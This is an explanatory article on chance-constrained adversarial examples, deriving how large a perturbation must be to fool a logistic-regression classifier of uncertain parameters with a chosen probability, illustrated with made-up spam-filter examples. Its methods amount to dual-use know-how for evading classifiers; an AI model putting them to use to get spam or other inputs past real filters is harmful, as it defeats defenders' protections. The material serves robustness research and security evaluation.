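# Chance-constrained adversarial examples: perturbations that fool a classifier with a chosen probability when its parameters are uncertain

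## Adversarial examples when the victim's parameters are unknown

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, usually slightly, so that a classifier gives it the wrong label. A classifier is a machine-learning model that sorts inputs, such as emails or photographs, into a fixed set of classes. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, when they found that changes too slight for a person to notice could make image classifiers mislabel pictures they had labelled correctly. Researchers already knew that simpler models had this weakness. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates demonstrations on linear spam filters to 2004.

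The usual way to compute an adversarial example assumes that the attacker knows the parameters of the classifier under attack, called the victim. These parameters are the numbers set by training. Often the attacker knows less. Someone trying to get an email past a company's filter may know what type of classifier the company uses and be able to collect similar email, but not have access to the company's training data or the classifier's parameters. NIST counts this kind of partial knowledge as a "gray-box" setting. The attacker may also be a security evaluator hired to test the classifier.

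A chance-constrained adversarial example is designed for a victim whose parameters are unknown. It is the input produced by the smallest change that makes the victim err with at least a chosen probability, taken over the parameters the victim might have. Gubri (2018), in *Adversarial Perturbation Intensity Achieving Chosen Intra-Technique Transferability Level for Logistic Regression*, formulated the problem this way and derived an approximate solution for logistic regression.

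### The smallest change when the parameters are known

That classifier is logistic regression. It takes an input x made of p numbers (the features) and computes a score

s(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ.

The parameters are the intercept β₀ and the slopes β₁ to βₚ. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns the score s into a predicted probability of class 1. If the score is positive, this probability is above one half and the classifier assigns the label 1; otherwise it assigns the label 0. The inputs with a score of zero form the decision boundary, which is a line when there are two features and a flat surface (a hyperplane) when there are more.

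Call the change to an input x0 a perturbation, δ, and measure its size by the Euclidean norm ‖δ‖, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Write w for the vector of slopes. Adding δ to the input changes the score by w·δ, and this product can never exceed ‖w‖‖δ‖ in absolute value. To bring the score from s(x0) to zero, δ must therefore have a length of at least |s(x0)|/‖w‖. Exactly one perturbation achieves that length, the step perpendicular to the boundary:

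δ₀ = −s(x0) w / ‖w‖².

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, build an attack on neural networks from this formula. The step ends on the boundary, so they lengthen the final perturbation by 2% to cross it. A shorter step in the same direction leaves the label unchanged, and *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) uses this property to check whether an attack has found the minimum perturbation.

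When a linear classifier's parameters are known, simple arithmetic is enough to find the smallest adversarial perturbation. Suppose a spam filter has two features and the score −10 + 3x₁ + 4x₂, where a positive score means spam. An email at (4, 2) scores 10. The slopes have norm 5, so the boundary is 2 units away, and the perpendicular step to it is (−1.2, −1.6). This step moves the email to (2.8, 0.4), where the score is 0. Any further step in the same direction makes the filter classify the email as not spam.

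### Two samples, two boundaries

The trouble starts with where the parameters come from. A company that fits a filter does so on a finite sample of email, and a different sample from the same population would have produced somewhat different numbers. This is ordinary sampling variation, and it implies no mistake on anyone's part. For large samples, as Gubri recalls from standard theory, the fitted parameters of an unregularised logistic regression follow approximately a normal distribution centred on the true ones. Its covariance matrix, which records how much each parameter varies and how they vary together, is

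Σ = (XᵀWX)⁻¹.

Here X holds the training inputs, one per row, with a 1 added to each for the intercept. W is a diagonal matrix with an entry π(1 − π) for each training example, where π is that example's probability of class 1. Examples near the boundary, where π is close to one half, get the most weight, and those with π close to 0 or 1 get almost none. Four times as much data of the same kind roughly halves the spread of the parameters.

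An attacker who cannot see the victim's parameters can train a substitute model, called a surrogate. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018), Demontis, Melis and colleagues describe an attacker who gathers a dataset, ideally from the same distribution as the victim's, fits a surrogate to it, and crafts an attack against the surrogate. The attack transfers if it also works on the victim. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) gives one reason to expect transfer, suggesting that models trained on different subsets of the same data end up with approximately the same weights because learning algorithms generalise.

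A perturbation that only just crosses the surrogate's decision boundary may not cross the victim's, even if the two classifiers are approximately the same. Suppose the made-up filter above is the surrogate, and two possible victims, fitted to other samples, have the scores −9.8 + 3.1x₁ + 3.9x₂ and −10.3 + 2.8x₁ + 4.3x₂. Both label the original email as spam by a wide margin, with scores of 10.4 and 9.5. At the altered email (2.8, 0.4), the first victim's score is 0.44, so the email is still labeled spam, while the second victim's score is −0.74 and the email gets through. The attacker has no way of telling which victim the email will face.

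The surrogate's perpendicular step fails on half of the possible victims if their parameters are distributed symmetrically around the surrogate's, because the victim's score at the altered input is then distributed symmetrically around zero. Gubri's equation gives the same result, since its solution for a required success probability of one half is this step with no lengthening.

The success rate is only roughly one half, because the surrogate is also fitted to a sample and its parameters contain errors. These errors tend to lower the rate, since the perpendicular step follows the surrogate's slopes, including noise that the victim's slopes don't share. On average the step removes only about ‖w‖²/(‖w‖² + v) of the victim's score, where w now stands for the true slopes and v for the summed sampling variances of the fitted ones. If v is a tenth of ‖w‖², about 9% of the score remains, and the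 success rate drops below one half. This hardly matters with a few well-estimated features, but it could matter a great deal with thousands of features and limited data.

The success probability of one half at the surrogate's boundary is also distinct from the 50% probability that the surrogate predicts for each class there. The predicted probability describes uncertainty about the input's label under one fixed set of parameters, whereas the success probability describes uncertainty about the victim's parameters. The two differ as soon as the input moves past the boundary. In Gubri's experiments, one email was altered to fool the victim with probability 95%. The surrogate's predicted probability of spam for that email was about 1% when the model was fitted without regularisation (a penalty on large parameters) and about 2% when it was fitted with it.

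### What happens when the step is longer

Szegedy and colleagues ran an early version of the experiment on neural networks. They split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into two halves and trained a network on each. They then computed minimal distortions of the test images that fooled one network every time, and tested the distorted images on a network of identical design trained on the other half. The second network misclassified 5.9% of them, and the rate was 8.2% when the networks' roles were swapped, compared with about 2% for unaltered images. Enlarging the same distortions by roughly two thirds raised the error rates to 43% and 27%. Random noise of the enlarged size produced errors of under 3%, so the direction of the distortion mattered as well as its size. The one-half rule does not apply to these networks, which are nonlinear and sort images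 into ten classes, but perturbations barely large enough to fool one network still usually failed on the other.

Adversarial examples can transfer between logistic regression models much more than half the time. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, trained five such models on separate sets of 10,000 MNIST digits and found that adversarial examples made for one fooled the others more than 94% of the time. But their perturbations were large, shifting each pixel by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Szegedy and colleagues had needed root-mean-square distortions of only 0.06 to 0.14 per pixel to defeat their linear MNIST classifiers completely. A rate of 94% is therefore what one might expect from perturbations two to five times as large as necessary, and it does not contradict the one-half rule.

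*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines the fooling rate, the usual measure of transferability, as the share of successful attacks on the surrogate that also succeed on the target. This rate averages over many inputs with the victim held fixed. An attacker with a single email to deliver would rather know the probability that this email succeeds, taken over all the victims it might face. Even when the fooling rate is high, some inputs may almost never transfer.

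Making a perturbation longer may not be enough to fool the victim, since the surrogate's perpendicular direction can be a poor one. In *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018) draw two linear classifiers that separate the same points, but moving perpendicular to the first boundary never reaches the second. They also prove that, under mild conditions, two linear classifiers trained on independent samples from one distribution very probably share a direction that works against both for most of the training points. But their construction of that direction uses both training sets, one of which the attacker does not have. Their definition also requires only that some distance along the direction is enough, without specifying the distance, which an attacker needs to know to keep the change small.

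Attackers who don't know the victim's parameters have mostly used the largest perturbations they are allowed. Demontis and colleagues fix a maximum size in advance and search within it for the perturbation that the surrogate misclassifies most confidently, on the grounds that such attacks are widely known to transfer better than minimal ones. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), a large study of attacks on computer-vision systems, later supported this with a reported correlation above 0.8 between the Euclidean size of a perturbation and the rate of misclassification. But using the same maximum size for every input ignores how uncertain the victim's answer is for a particular one. Some inputs are changed more than necessary and others too little, and the attacker has no stated probability of fooling the victim in either case.

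### Asking for a probability

The alternative is to fix the required success probability, α, first and let it determine the size of the perturbation. A chance constraint requires a condition to hold with at least a stated probability. The idea comes from operations research, where Charnes and Cooper (1959) developed it in *Chance-Constrained Programming* for planning under uncertainty. Here, the victim must misclassify the altered input with probability at least α.

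When the uncertainty is normal, the required distance depends on α through the normal quantile z, the point below which a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls with probability α. It is 0 for α = 0.5, 1.282 for 0.9, 1.645 for 0.95 and 2.326 for 0.99. Suppose, unrealistically, that the attacker of the made-up filter knows the victim's slopes exactly and is unsure only of the intercept, with a standard deviation of 1. To be 95% sure of a negative score, the attacker has to bring the expected score down to −1.645 instead of 0. The email must then move 11.645/5, or about 2.33 units, compared with 2 units to reach the surrogate's boundary. For 99% the distance is about 2.47 units.

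In practice the slopes are uncertain too, which makes the problem difficult. The spread of the victim's possible scores then changes as the attacker moves the input, and it changes much more in some directions than in others. Moving further along a direction whose slope is poorly estimated may increase the spread nearly as fast as it lowers the expected score.

A defender may instead want a worst-case certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation up to a given size changes a particular classifier's output at a given input. For a known linear classifier, the perpendicular distance from x0 to the decision boundary, |s(x0)|/‖w‖, provides this certificate because no shorter perturbation can change the label.

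An attacker who does not know the victim's parameters can start by moving the input to the surrogate's decision boundary, where the attack has at best an even chance of success. The remaining problem is to find how much further the input must move for the attack to succeed with a probability chosen in advance.

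## Writing down the probability constraint

Gubri states the problem for any type of classifier. Write y₀ for the true label of the input x0. The attacker looks for the perturbation that solves

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to P( F(x0 + δ; θ) ≠ y₀ ) ≥ α.

F is the victim's prediction function, including the type of model and any processing of the raw input, and θ denotes its fitted parameters. The attacker treats both as random, assigning a probability to each type of model the victim might use and, within each type, a distribution over the possible parameters. An attacker who knows the victim completely puts all the probability on one function and one set of parameters. P is then either 0 or 1, and for any α above 0 the problem becomes the ordinary search for the smallest adversarial perturbation. Gubri calls an input that meets the constraint an α-adversarial example.

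Uncertainty about the type of model can limit how high α can be set. Suppose the attacker thinks there is a 90% chance that the classifier is a logistic regression and a 10% chance that it is a decision tree. A perturbation that is certain to fool the logistic regression has a success probability of 0.9 + 0.1q, where q is its chance of fooling the tree. This probability reaches 0.95 only if q is at least 0.5. If no perturbation can fool the tree, the success probability cannot exceed 0.9, however large the perturbation.

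For a spam email and a filter that computes a score, the constraint is equivalent to requiring the α-quantile of the victim's score to be zero or less. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) points out the same equivalence with value at risk, a measure of loss used in finance. The size of a failure therefore doesn't matter. At α = 0.95, the remaining 5% of victims can either only just catch the email or catch it with near certainty.

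### The case Gubri solves

Gubri then narrows the problem to a victim that uses binary logistic regression. The attacker knows which features the victim uses, how it fits the model and how strongly it regularises. The attacker lacks the victim's training data but has a separate sample from the same population. F is therefore fixed, and only the fitted parameters vary, following the approximately normal distribution described earlier.

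Gubri's results suggest that an attacker needs to know the fitting method. He fitted unregularised logistic regressions to the same spam data with two software routines, and their accuracy on new email was almost identical (92.6% and 92.8%). Yet for one email at α = 0.95, the required perturbation was 12 times as long as the surrogate's step to the boundary with the first fit, and only 1.33 times as long with the second. Most of the gap came from a single coefficient, about −48 in one fit and −3 in the other. Both routines should maximise the same likelihood, so at least one probably stopped early on a coefficient that the data barely determine. An attacker who assumes the wrong routine could miss the required probability by a wide margin.

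Gubri also lets x0 + δ be any list of real numbers. Word counts cannot be negative, so the solution may not correspond to a possible email. Restricting the search to possible emails can lengthen the smallest perturbation but cannot shorten it.

### What counts as a misclassification

The constraint compares the classifier's prediction on the altered input with the true label of the original input. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found that researchers compare this prediction with one of three labels, which are the classifier's prediction on the original, the true label of the original, or the true label of the altered input. All three comparisons give the same result when the classifier labels the original correctly and the alteration doesn't change the true label.

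When the victim is unknown, so is its prediction on the original input. In one of Gubri's examples, the victim mislabels an unmodified photograph of a cat with probability 0.88. If success means that the prediction differs from the true label, the smallest perturbation is zero for α = 0.75, but for α = 0.9 the attacker has to push the photograph further onto the wrong side of the decision boundary.

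Now suppose success meant changing the victim's answer. A perturbation of zero would never succeed. If a perturbation moves every possible victim's score the same way, pushing towards "dog" could change the answer of at most 12% of victims. Reaching 0.75 would require pushing towards "cat", which would correct the victims' mistakes. This is a good reason to define success by the original's true label, as Gubri does. An evaluator should still count the zero perturbations separately, because they succeed through the victims' ordinary errors rather than the attack.

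The true label of the altered input matters more as α rises, because longer perturbations are more likely to change that label. If an attacker removes everything that made an email spam, a filter that lets it through has made no mistake. Diochnos and his co-authors show how far the definitions can diverge for simple rules that answer "yes" only when every feature on a list is present. By their formulas, if the learned rule lists 50 features and the true rule lists 5 of them, changing the learned rule's answer takes 25 flipped features on average, but reaching an input that it gets wrong takes at most 6. However, someone has to label the altered inputs. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) also uses the true label of the original, partly because labels for altered inputs are rarely available.

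### Fixing the probability or fixing the size

An evaluator may prefer to set the largest acceptable size, ε, and ask how likely an attack of that size is to succeed:

maximise P( F(x0 + δ; θ) ≠ y₀ ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Kannan and Luedtke (2018), in *A stochastic approximation method for approximating the efficient frontier*, use this reversal for chance-constrained problems in general. Varying the limit on the objective value traces the same curve as varying the required probability. If r is the smallest perturbation size that achieves a success probability of α, then a size limit of r is enough to achieve α, and any lower limit is not.

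In the made-up spam filter example, moving the email a distance ε straight towards the boundary lowers its expected score to 10 − 5ε. If only the intercept is uncertain, again with a standard deviation of 1, the success probability is Φ(5ε − 10), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. A limit of 2.2 units gives 84%, and 2.4 units gives 98%. Solving for the distance gives (10 + z)/5, which agrees with the distances found earlier for a fixed α.

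When the attacker cannot reach probability α, as with the decision tree above, the fixed-probability problem has no solution, but the fixed-size problem still gives the highest probability the attacker can get. Kannan and Luedtke recommend computing the whole curve before choosing a level.

Ordinary attacks divide along similar lines. *Adversarial Pruning* (2024) distinguishes minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest perturbation that works, from maximum-confidence attacks, which search within a fixed perturbation size, as Demontis and colleagues do. In *Wild Patterns* (2017), Biggio and Roli favour maximum-confidence attacks for security testing and see minimal perturbations as a way to study a model's sensitivity. However, the confidence in these attacks is that of one model, so it does not measure the probability of fooling a classifier whose parameters are uncertain.

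Gubri (2023) comes closer in his doctoral dissertation, *What Matters in Model Training to Transfer Adversarial Examples*. He fixes the perturbation's size and minimises the predicted probability of the true label, averaged over possible victims. Minimising this average can still select a perturbation that fools fewer victims. For example, with ten equally likely victims and two classes, one perturbation might bring the true label's probability to 45% for every victim, which fools all ten. Another might bring it to 5% for six victims and 90% for the other four. The second perturbation has a lower average, 39%, but fools only six.

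### One input over many victims, or many inputs on one victim

The outcomes of an attack form a grid with a row for each input and a column for each possible victim. A cell contains a 1 if the perturbation made for that input fools that victim, and a 0 otherwise. The chance constraint applies to the average of a row, weighted by the attacker's probabilities for the victims. A robustness test usually reports the average of a column.

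Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, argue that such tests should cover a range of perturbation sizes, because the ranking of two models can reverse as the size grows. They plot the share of inputs that a model still labels correctly at each size. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) notes that minimum-norm attacks produce this curve without a new run for each size. This curve looks much like the curve of size against success probability, but it describes many inputs and one model. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) likewise defines adversarial risk as a probability over data points for a fixed predictor.

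If nine of ten inputs fool every victim and the tenth fools none, a test on any victim gives a success rate of 90%, even though the tenth input has no chance of success. If instead every input fools nine of ten victims, and the same victim is never fooled, each input has a success probability of 0.9, but a test gives 100% or 0% depending on the victim.

The choice of inputs also affects the column average. In his dissertation, Gubri counts only inputs that all the target models label correctly before the attack. This rule would probably exclude the cat photograph, which his 2018 definition counts as a success even with no perturbation.

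### Ten attacks on the same victim

Suppose an attacker prepares ten spam emails, each with a success probability of 0.95, and sends them all to one company. The same parameters decide all ten outcomes, so the outcomes are not independent. The chance that all ten get through therefore can't be calculated by multiplying the individual probabilities, which would give 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60.

The made-up filter shows the extreme case, in which only the intercept is uncertain. The attacker gives each of ten emails an expected score of −1.645. If the victim's intercept exceeds the surrogate's by more than 1.645, the victim catches all ten. Otherwise all ten get through, which happens with probability 0.95, so sending ten emails instead of one does not raise the chance that at least one arrives.

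Uncertain slopes weaken this link, since emails with different features depend on different slopes. Even without knowing how strong the link is, the attacker can tell that all ten emails succeed with a probability between 0.5 and 0.95. The lower limit holds because the chance of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the ten separate chances of failure, 0.5. The upper limit is the chance that any single email succeeds. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling Dempster-Shafer theory and probability bounds analysis*, by Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, reviews bounds for risk assessments where the dependence between variables is only partly known.

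Shared parameters can also make the joint probability lower than the product of the individual probabilities. Suppose the attacker wants one spam email to get through and one legitimate email to be blocked, each with probability 0.95. The first attack fails if the victim's intercept is too high, and the second fails if it is too low. The two failures can't happen together, so both attacks succeed with probability 1 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.90, slightly less than 0.95² = 0.9025.

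An attacker who wants a 0.95 probability that all ten emails arrive should state this as a single requirement, called a joint chance constraint. *Chance constrained optimization of energy intensive production as beneficial power units* (2025) explains that many applications use separate constraints instead because they are easier to compute. Setting each email's success probability to 0.995 always satisfies the joint constraint, since the probability that any of the ten fails is then at most 0.05. In the made-up filter, 0.95 per email is already enough, so the stricter setting would needlessly lengthen each move from 2.33 to 2.52 units.

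### A frequency or a belief

The success probability can be read as a long-run frequency or as a degree of belief. *Linking Models and Experiments, Volume 2* gives the frequency reading that engineers use, in which reliability is the proportion of systems that meet a requirement over the long run. Here, if the company collected a new training sample and refit its filter many times, 95% of the resulting filters would let the altered email through. On the belief reading, the company has one filter, already trained, and 95% is how strongly the attacker believes that it will let the email through.

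Gubri's 2018 paper contains both readings. It describes the victim's parameters as "fixed but unknown" and also promises an "expected misclassification rate". His dissertation adopts the belief reading and treats the parameters as random from the attacker's "subjective view". Under that reading, the attacker must also account for uncertainty about the centre of the distribution of possible victims, since the surrogate's parameters are only estimates.

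The readings give different probabilities once the attacker learns something about the victim. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, classify uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and as aleatory otherwise. Uncertainty about a filter already in use is epistemic in this sense. Suppose the attacker of the made-up filter sends a test email with an expected score of −1 and the victim blocks it. The victim's intercept must then exceed the surrogate's by more than 1. The attacker's belief that an email prepared to succeed with probability 0.95 will get through should drop to about 68%, although 95% of all possible refitted filters would still let it through.

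The frequency reading applies literally if the company refits its filter every week on new data. Ten emails sent in ten different weeks then go to ten different filters. If the training samples are independent and the attacker has the right distribution for the victim filters, the chance that all ten emails get through is about 0.60.

The probability also depends on what changes from one refit to the next. In the 2018 paper, the uncertainty comes from the victim's unknown training data, since refitting a logistic regression to the same data should give the same parameters. The dissertation assumes that the attacker knows the training data, so the uncertainty comes from a neural network's random starting weights and the random selection of examples at each training step. The two works therefore average over different sets of victims, and a perturbation that succeeds with 95% probability over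 one set may not do so over the other.

### What else can be random

Other researchers use probability constraints with a different source of randomness. *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples* (2020) keeps the network fixed and bounds the probability that random noise in the input causes an error. In *Chance constrained conic-segmentation support vector machine with uncertain data* (2021), the data are random and the constraint guides the choice of classifier, so that it makes errors with only a small probability. A victim may also randomise its predictions, and an attacker may randomise the perturbation. A success probability of 95% has a different meaning in each case:

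| What is random | What is fixed | What 95% means |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's parameters | The input and the perturbation | Possible victims with a total probability of 95% mislabel this altered input |
| The prediction procedure | The victim's parameters and the altered input | The victim mislabels the altered input in 95% of repeated predictions |
| The attacker's noise | The victim and the original input | 95% of the perturbations the attacker might draw succeed |
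| The input | The classifier and the method of attack, if any | The classifier mislabels 95% of inputs from the stated distribution |

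## Solving for logistic regression along a fixed direction

The smallest perturbation that meets the constraint could point in any direction, so Gubri makes the search manageable by fixing the direction first. The attacker computes an ordinary adversarial perturbation δ₀ on the surrogate, then looks for the intensity λ closest to zero for which λδ₀ fools the victim with probability at least α. Any attack on the surrogate can produce δ₀, but Gubri uses the perpendicular step, so λ = 1 puts the input exactly on the surrogate's decision boundary. This method gives the smallest perturbation along one line, and a different direction may allow a smaller one.

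Take a made-up surrogate with the parameters β̂ = (1, 2, 1), intercept first, so that its score is 1 + 2x₁ + x₂. The input x0 = (1, 1) has true label 1 and a score of 4. The slopes are w = (2, 1), with squared norm 5, and the perpendicular step is

δ₀ = −(4/5)(2, 1) = (−1.6, −0.8),

which has norm 1.79. Suppose the attacker's uncertainty about the victim's parameters has a diagonal covariance matrix Σ, with variances of 0.04 for the intercept, 1 for the slope of x₁ and 0.01 for the slope of x₂. The slope of x₁ is then poorly known, with a standard deviation of 1 around an estimate of 2. The slope of x₂ has a standard deviation of only 0.1.

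### Where the covariance comes from

For a victim fitted by maximum likelihood, the standard method without regularisation, Gubri uses the classical normal approximation described earlier. Its covariance is Σ = H⁻¹, where H = XᵀWX is the Fisher information matrix. The approximation assumes that the number of features stays fixed while the number of training examples n grows, as Sur and Candès (2018) state in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*. The estimates also have a small bias, which *Accurate Inference for Penalized Logistic Regression* (2024) puts at order 1/n. The standard deviations shrink only as 1/√n, so the bias becomes negligible by comparison in large samples.

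Many classifiers use ridge regularisation, which subtracts κ times the sum of the squared parameters from the log-likelihood before maximising it. (Most papers call this penalty λ, the letter used here for the intensity.) Gubri takes the covariance of ridge estimates from *Ridge Estimators in Logistic Regression* by le Cessie and van Houwelingen (1992):

Σ = (H + 2κI)⁻¹ H (H + 2κI)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. *Flexible co-data learning for high-dimensional prediction* (2020) repeats the derivation, which replaces the equation that defines the estimates with a straight-line approximation. The ridge estimates solve Xᵀ(y − π) = 2κβ, where y holds the training labels and π the predicted probabilities. Approximating this equation around the true parameters β gives

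β̂ ≈ (H + 2κI)⁻¹ (Hβ + Xᵀ(y − π)),

with π now evaluated at the true parameters. The only random part is Xᵀ(y − π), which has mean 0 and covariance H. Multiplying it by (H + 2κI)⁻¹ produces the covariance above, and setting κ = 0 recovers H⁻¹.

The same approximation gives the mean of the ridge estimates, (H + 2κI)⁻¹Hβ. *Better prediction by use of co-data* (Van de Wiel, Lien and colleagues, 2014) uses this mean alongside the same covariance. The mean is generally closer to zero than the true parameters, so ridge estimates are biased. This need not be a problem for the attacker, who wants to know where the victim's estimates lie, whether or not they are correct. A surrogate fitted with the same penalty to a similar amount of data has the same bias.

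The attacker has to get the penalty's scale right. Blagus and Goeman (2020), in *Mean squared error of ridge estimators in logistic regression*, subtract κ/2 times the sum of the squared coefficients, so κ appears in their formulas where Gubri has 2κ. Putting a penalty reported on one scale into a formula written for the other doubles or halves its effect. Blagus and Goeman also describe versions of ridge that leave the intercept out of the penalty, in which case the entry of I for the intercept becomes 0.

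Gubri estimates the unknown quantities from the surrogate. The estimate of H uses the surrogate's training inputs and predicted probabilities, and the surrogate's parameters β̂ serve as the mean for the victim's parameters. Errors in these estimates carry over into the success probability.

### The victim's score along the line

Let x̃0 be the input with a 1 in front for the intercept, and δ̃0 the perpendicular step with a 0 in front. The score of a victim with parameters β at the altered input is (x̃0 + λδ̃0)ᵀβ. This is a sum of the parameters, each multiplied by a fixed number, so it follows a normal distribution if the parameters do.

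Let s be the surrogate's score at x0. The perpendicular step removes exactly s from the surrogate's score, so the mean of the victim's score at intensity λ is s(1 − λ). The variance is

v(λ) = a + 2bλ + cλ²,

where a = x̃0ᵀΣx̃0, b = x̃0ᵀΣδ̃0 and c = δ̃0ᵀΣδ̃0. Here a is the variance of the victim's score at the original input, c is the variance of the change that the step δ₀ makes to this score, and b is the covariance between the two.

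In the example, a = 1.05, b = −1.608 and c = 2.5664. The victim's score therefore has mean 4(1 − λ) and variance 1.05 − 3.216λ + 2.5664λ². At the original input, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 1.02, so almost every possible victim assigns the correct label.

A victim misclassifies an input with true label 1 when its score is zero or less. The success probability is therefore

Φ( s(λ − 1) / √v(λ) ).

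At λ = 1 this probability is 50%, as expected on the surrogate's boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues lengthen the step by 2% to make sure it crosses a known boundary, but in the example this raises the probability only to 55%.

### Solving for the intensity

Either the original input already meets the constraint, in which case λ = 0, or the success probability at the best λ equals α exactly. If it were higher than α, the attacker could shorten the step slightly and still meet the constraint. Gubri reaches the same conclusion from the standard optimality conditions for constrained problems. For label 1 the equation to solve is

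s(λ − 1) = z√v(λ),

where z is the normal quantile for α. Squaring both sides and collecting powers of λ gives a quadratic equation:

(s² − z²c)λ² − 2(s² + z²b)λ + (s² − z²a) = 0.

Gubri writes it more compactly, with the matrix A = β̂β̂ᵀ − z²Σ:

λ² δ̃0ᵀAδ̃0 + 2λ x̃0ᵀAδ̃0 + x̃0ᵀAx̃0 = 0.

This form also works for a δ₀ that does not end on the surrogate's boundary.

For α = 0.95, z² is 2.706 and the example becomes

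9.056λ² − 23.299λ + 13.159 = 0,

with roots of about 1.735 and 0.837. Squaring has introduced one root too many. At λ = 1.735, the victim's score has mean −2.94 and standard deviation 1.79. Zero lies 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, so the success probability is 0.95. At λ = 0.837, the mean is +0.65 and the standard deviation 0.40, so zero lies 1.645 standard deviations below the mean and the success probability is only 0.05.

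Gubri keeps the root that satisfies the equation before squaring. When α is above one half, z is positive, so s(λ − 1) must be positive. For an input that the surrogate labels correctly, this means λ must be greater than 1. The attacker in the example therefore uses λ = 1.735, which gives the perturbation (−2.78, −1.39). Its norm is 3.10, compared with 1.79 for the step to the boundary.

### Label 0, and inputs that need no change

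When the true label is 0, the victim errs if its score is positive, so the success probability is Φ(s(1 − λ)/√v(λ)). Gubri handles this case by replacing α with 1 − α, which changes the sign of z. The quadratic contains only z², so it is the same for both labels and only the choice of root changes.

Another input to the same surrogate, x0 = (2, −3), has a score of 2 and a perpendicular step of (−0.8, −0.4). For α = 0.9, the roots are about 1.553 and −0.608. If the true label is 1, the attacker has to cross the boundary and uses λ = 1.553. If the true label is 0, the surrogate already misclassifies the input, and the attacker uses λ = −0.608. The negative λ moves the input away from the boundary, as with the mislabelled cat photograph.

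The attacker should check λ = 0 before solving the quadratic. For example, if (2, −3) has true label 0, the victim misclassifies it with probability 0.84 before any change, so α = 0.75 requires no perturbation. The quadratic for α = 0.75 still has a root at λ = 0.426, which also satisfies the equation before squaring. Using this root would move the input towards the boundary and reduce the success probability from 0.84 to 0.75.

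### What a longer step can and cannot achieve

In the example with x0 = (1, 1), raising α from 0.95 to 0.99 more than triples the length of the perturbation:

| Required success probability (α) | Normal quantile (z) | Intensity (λ) | Norm of the perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.79 |
| 0.9 | 1.282 | 1.405 | 2.51 |
| 0.95 | 1.645 | 1.735 | 3.10 |
| 0.975 | 1.960 | 2.380 | 4.26 |
| 0.99 | 2.326 | 6.115 | 10.94 |
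| 0.993 | 2.457 | 24.2 | 43.3 |
| 0.995 | 2.576 | None | None |

As λ grows, the mean of the victim's score falls in proportion to λ, but its standard deviation eventually grows in proportion to λ too, so their ratio levels off at s/√c = 4/√2.5664 ≈ 2.497. The success probability therefore approaches Φ(2.497) ≈ 0.994, and no intensity raises it to 0.995.

The missing 0.6% consists of victims whose score rises in the direction of δ₀. The surrogate's slope for x₁ is 2 with a standard deviation of 1, so a few possible victims have a slope well below zero. Moving the input further along the line raises the probability these victims assign to the correct label.

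This limit is the same for every input to the surrogate. A higher score s at the original input requires a longer perpendicular step, and the two effects cancel, leaving

s/√c = ‖w‖² / √(wᵀΣ_w w)

for a positive score, where Σ_w is the part of the covariance matrix that concerns the slopes. In the example this is 5/√4.01, which again gives 2.497. An attacker can compute the limit from the surrogate's slopes and their covariance before looking at any input. The uncertainty of the intercept affects how quickly the success probability approaches the limit, but has no effect on the limit itself.

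The limit also explains why the required intensity rises so steeply. As z approaches s/√c, the coefficient of λ² in the quadratic, s² − z²c, falls to zero and the root that the attacker needs grows without bound. In the example, the coefficient is 9.06 for α = 0.95, 2.11 for 0.99 and 0.50 for 0.993. Gubri also saw intensities climb sharply in his spam experiment as α approached 1.

Above the limit, the quadratic can still have real roots. For α = 0.995 they are about 0.787 and −11.2, and both give a success probability of 0.005. A program that picked the larger root without checking it would return an attack that almost always fails.

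A similar quadratic appears in Fieller's method, which constructs a confidence interval for the ratio of two uncertain quantities. The interval becomes unbounded if the denominator could plausibly be zero. The intensity needed to reach a particular victim's boundary is also such a ratio, the victim's score at x₀ divided by the amount by which δ₀ lowers that score. If this amount is too uncertain, no finite intensity will fool the required share of victims.

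### When the success probability peaks

The limit is not always the highest success probability along the line. The curve can rise above it, reach a maximum and then come back down. Differentiating s(λ − 1)/√v(λ) for an input with label 1 and a positive score shows that its slope has the same sign as

(a + b) + (b + c)λ.

This expression is linear in λ, so the success probability has at most one turning point, at λ = −(a + b)/(b + c). At λ = 1 the expression equals v(1), the variance at the surrogate's boundary. This is positive, so the success probability is rising as the input crosses the boundary. It can fall later only if b + c is negative, meaning the variance of the victim's score is still decreasing at the boundary.

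For x0 = (1, 1), b + c is 0.958, so the success probability keeps rising towards its limit after the boundary. The turning point is a minimum at λ = 0.58, so the first part of the move makes success less likely, even though it lowers the victim's expected score. This happens because the move brings x₁ close to zero, where the uncertain slope of x₁ hardly affects the score and nearly all the possible victims assign the correct label.

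The input (2, −3) behaves differently if we suppose its true label is 1. At the surrogate's boundary x₁ is still 1.2, and moving further along the line brings it closer to zero, so the variance is still falling (b + c = −0.946). The success probability peaks at λ = 2.69. At that point the expected score is well below zero and its uncertainty is small, so success is practically certain. Beyond the peak, x₁ becomes more negative, the uncertainty grows again, and the success probability falls towards 0.994.

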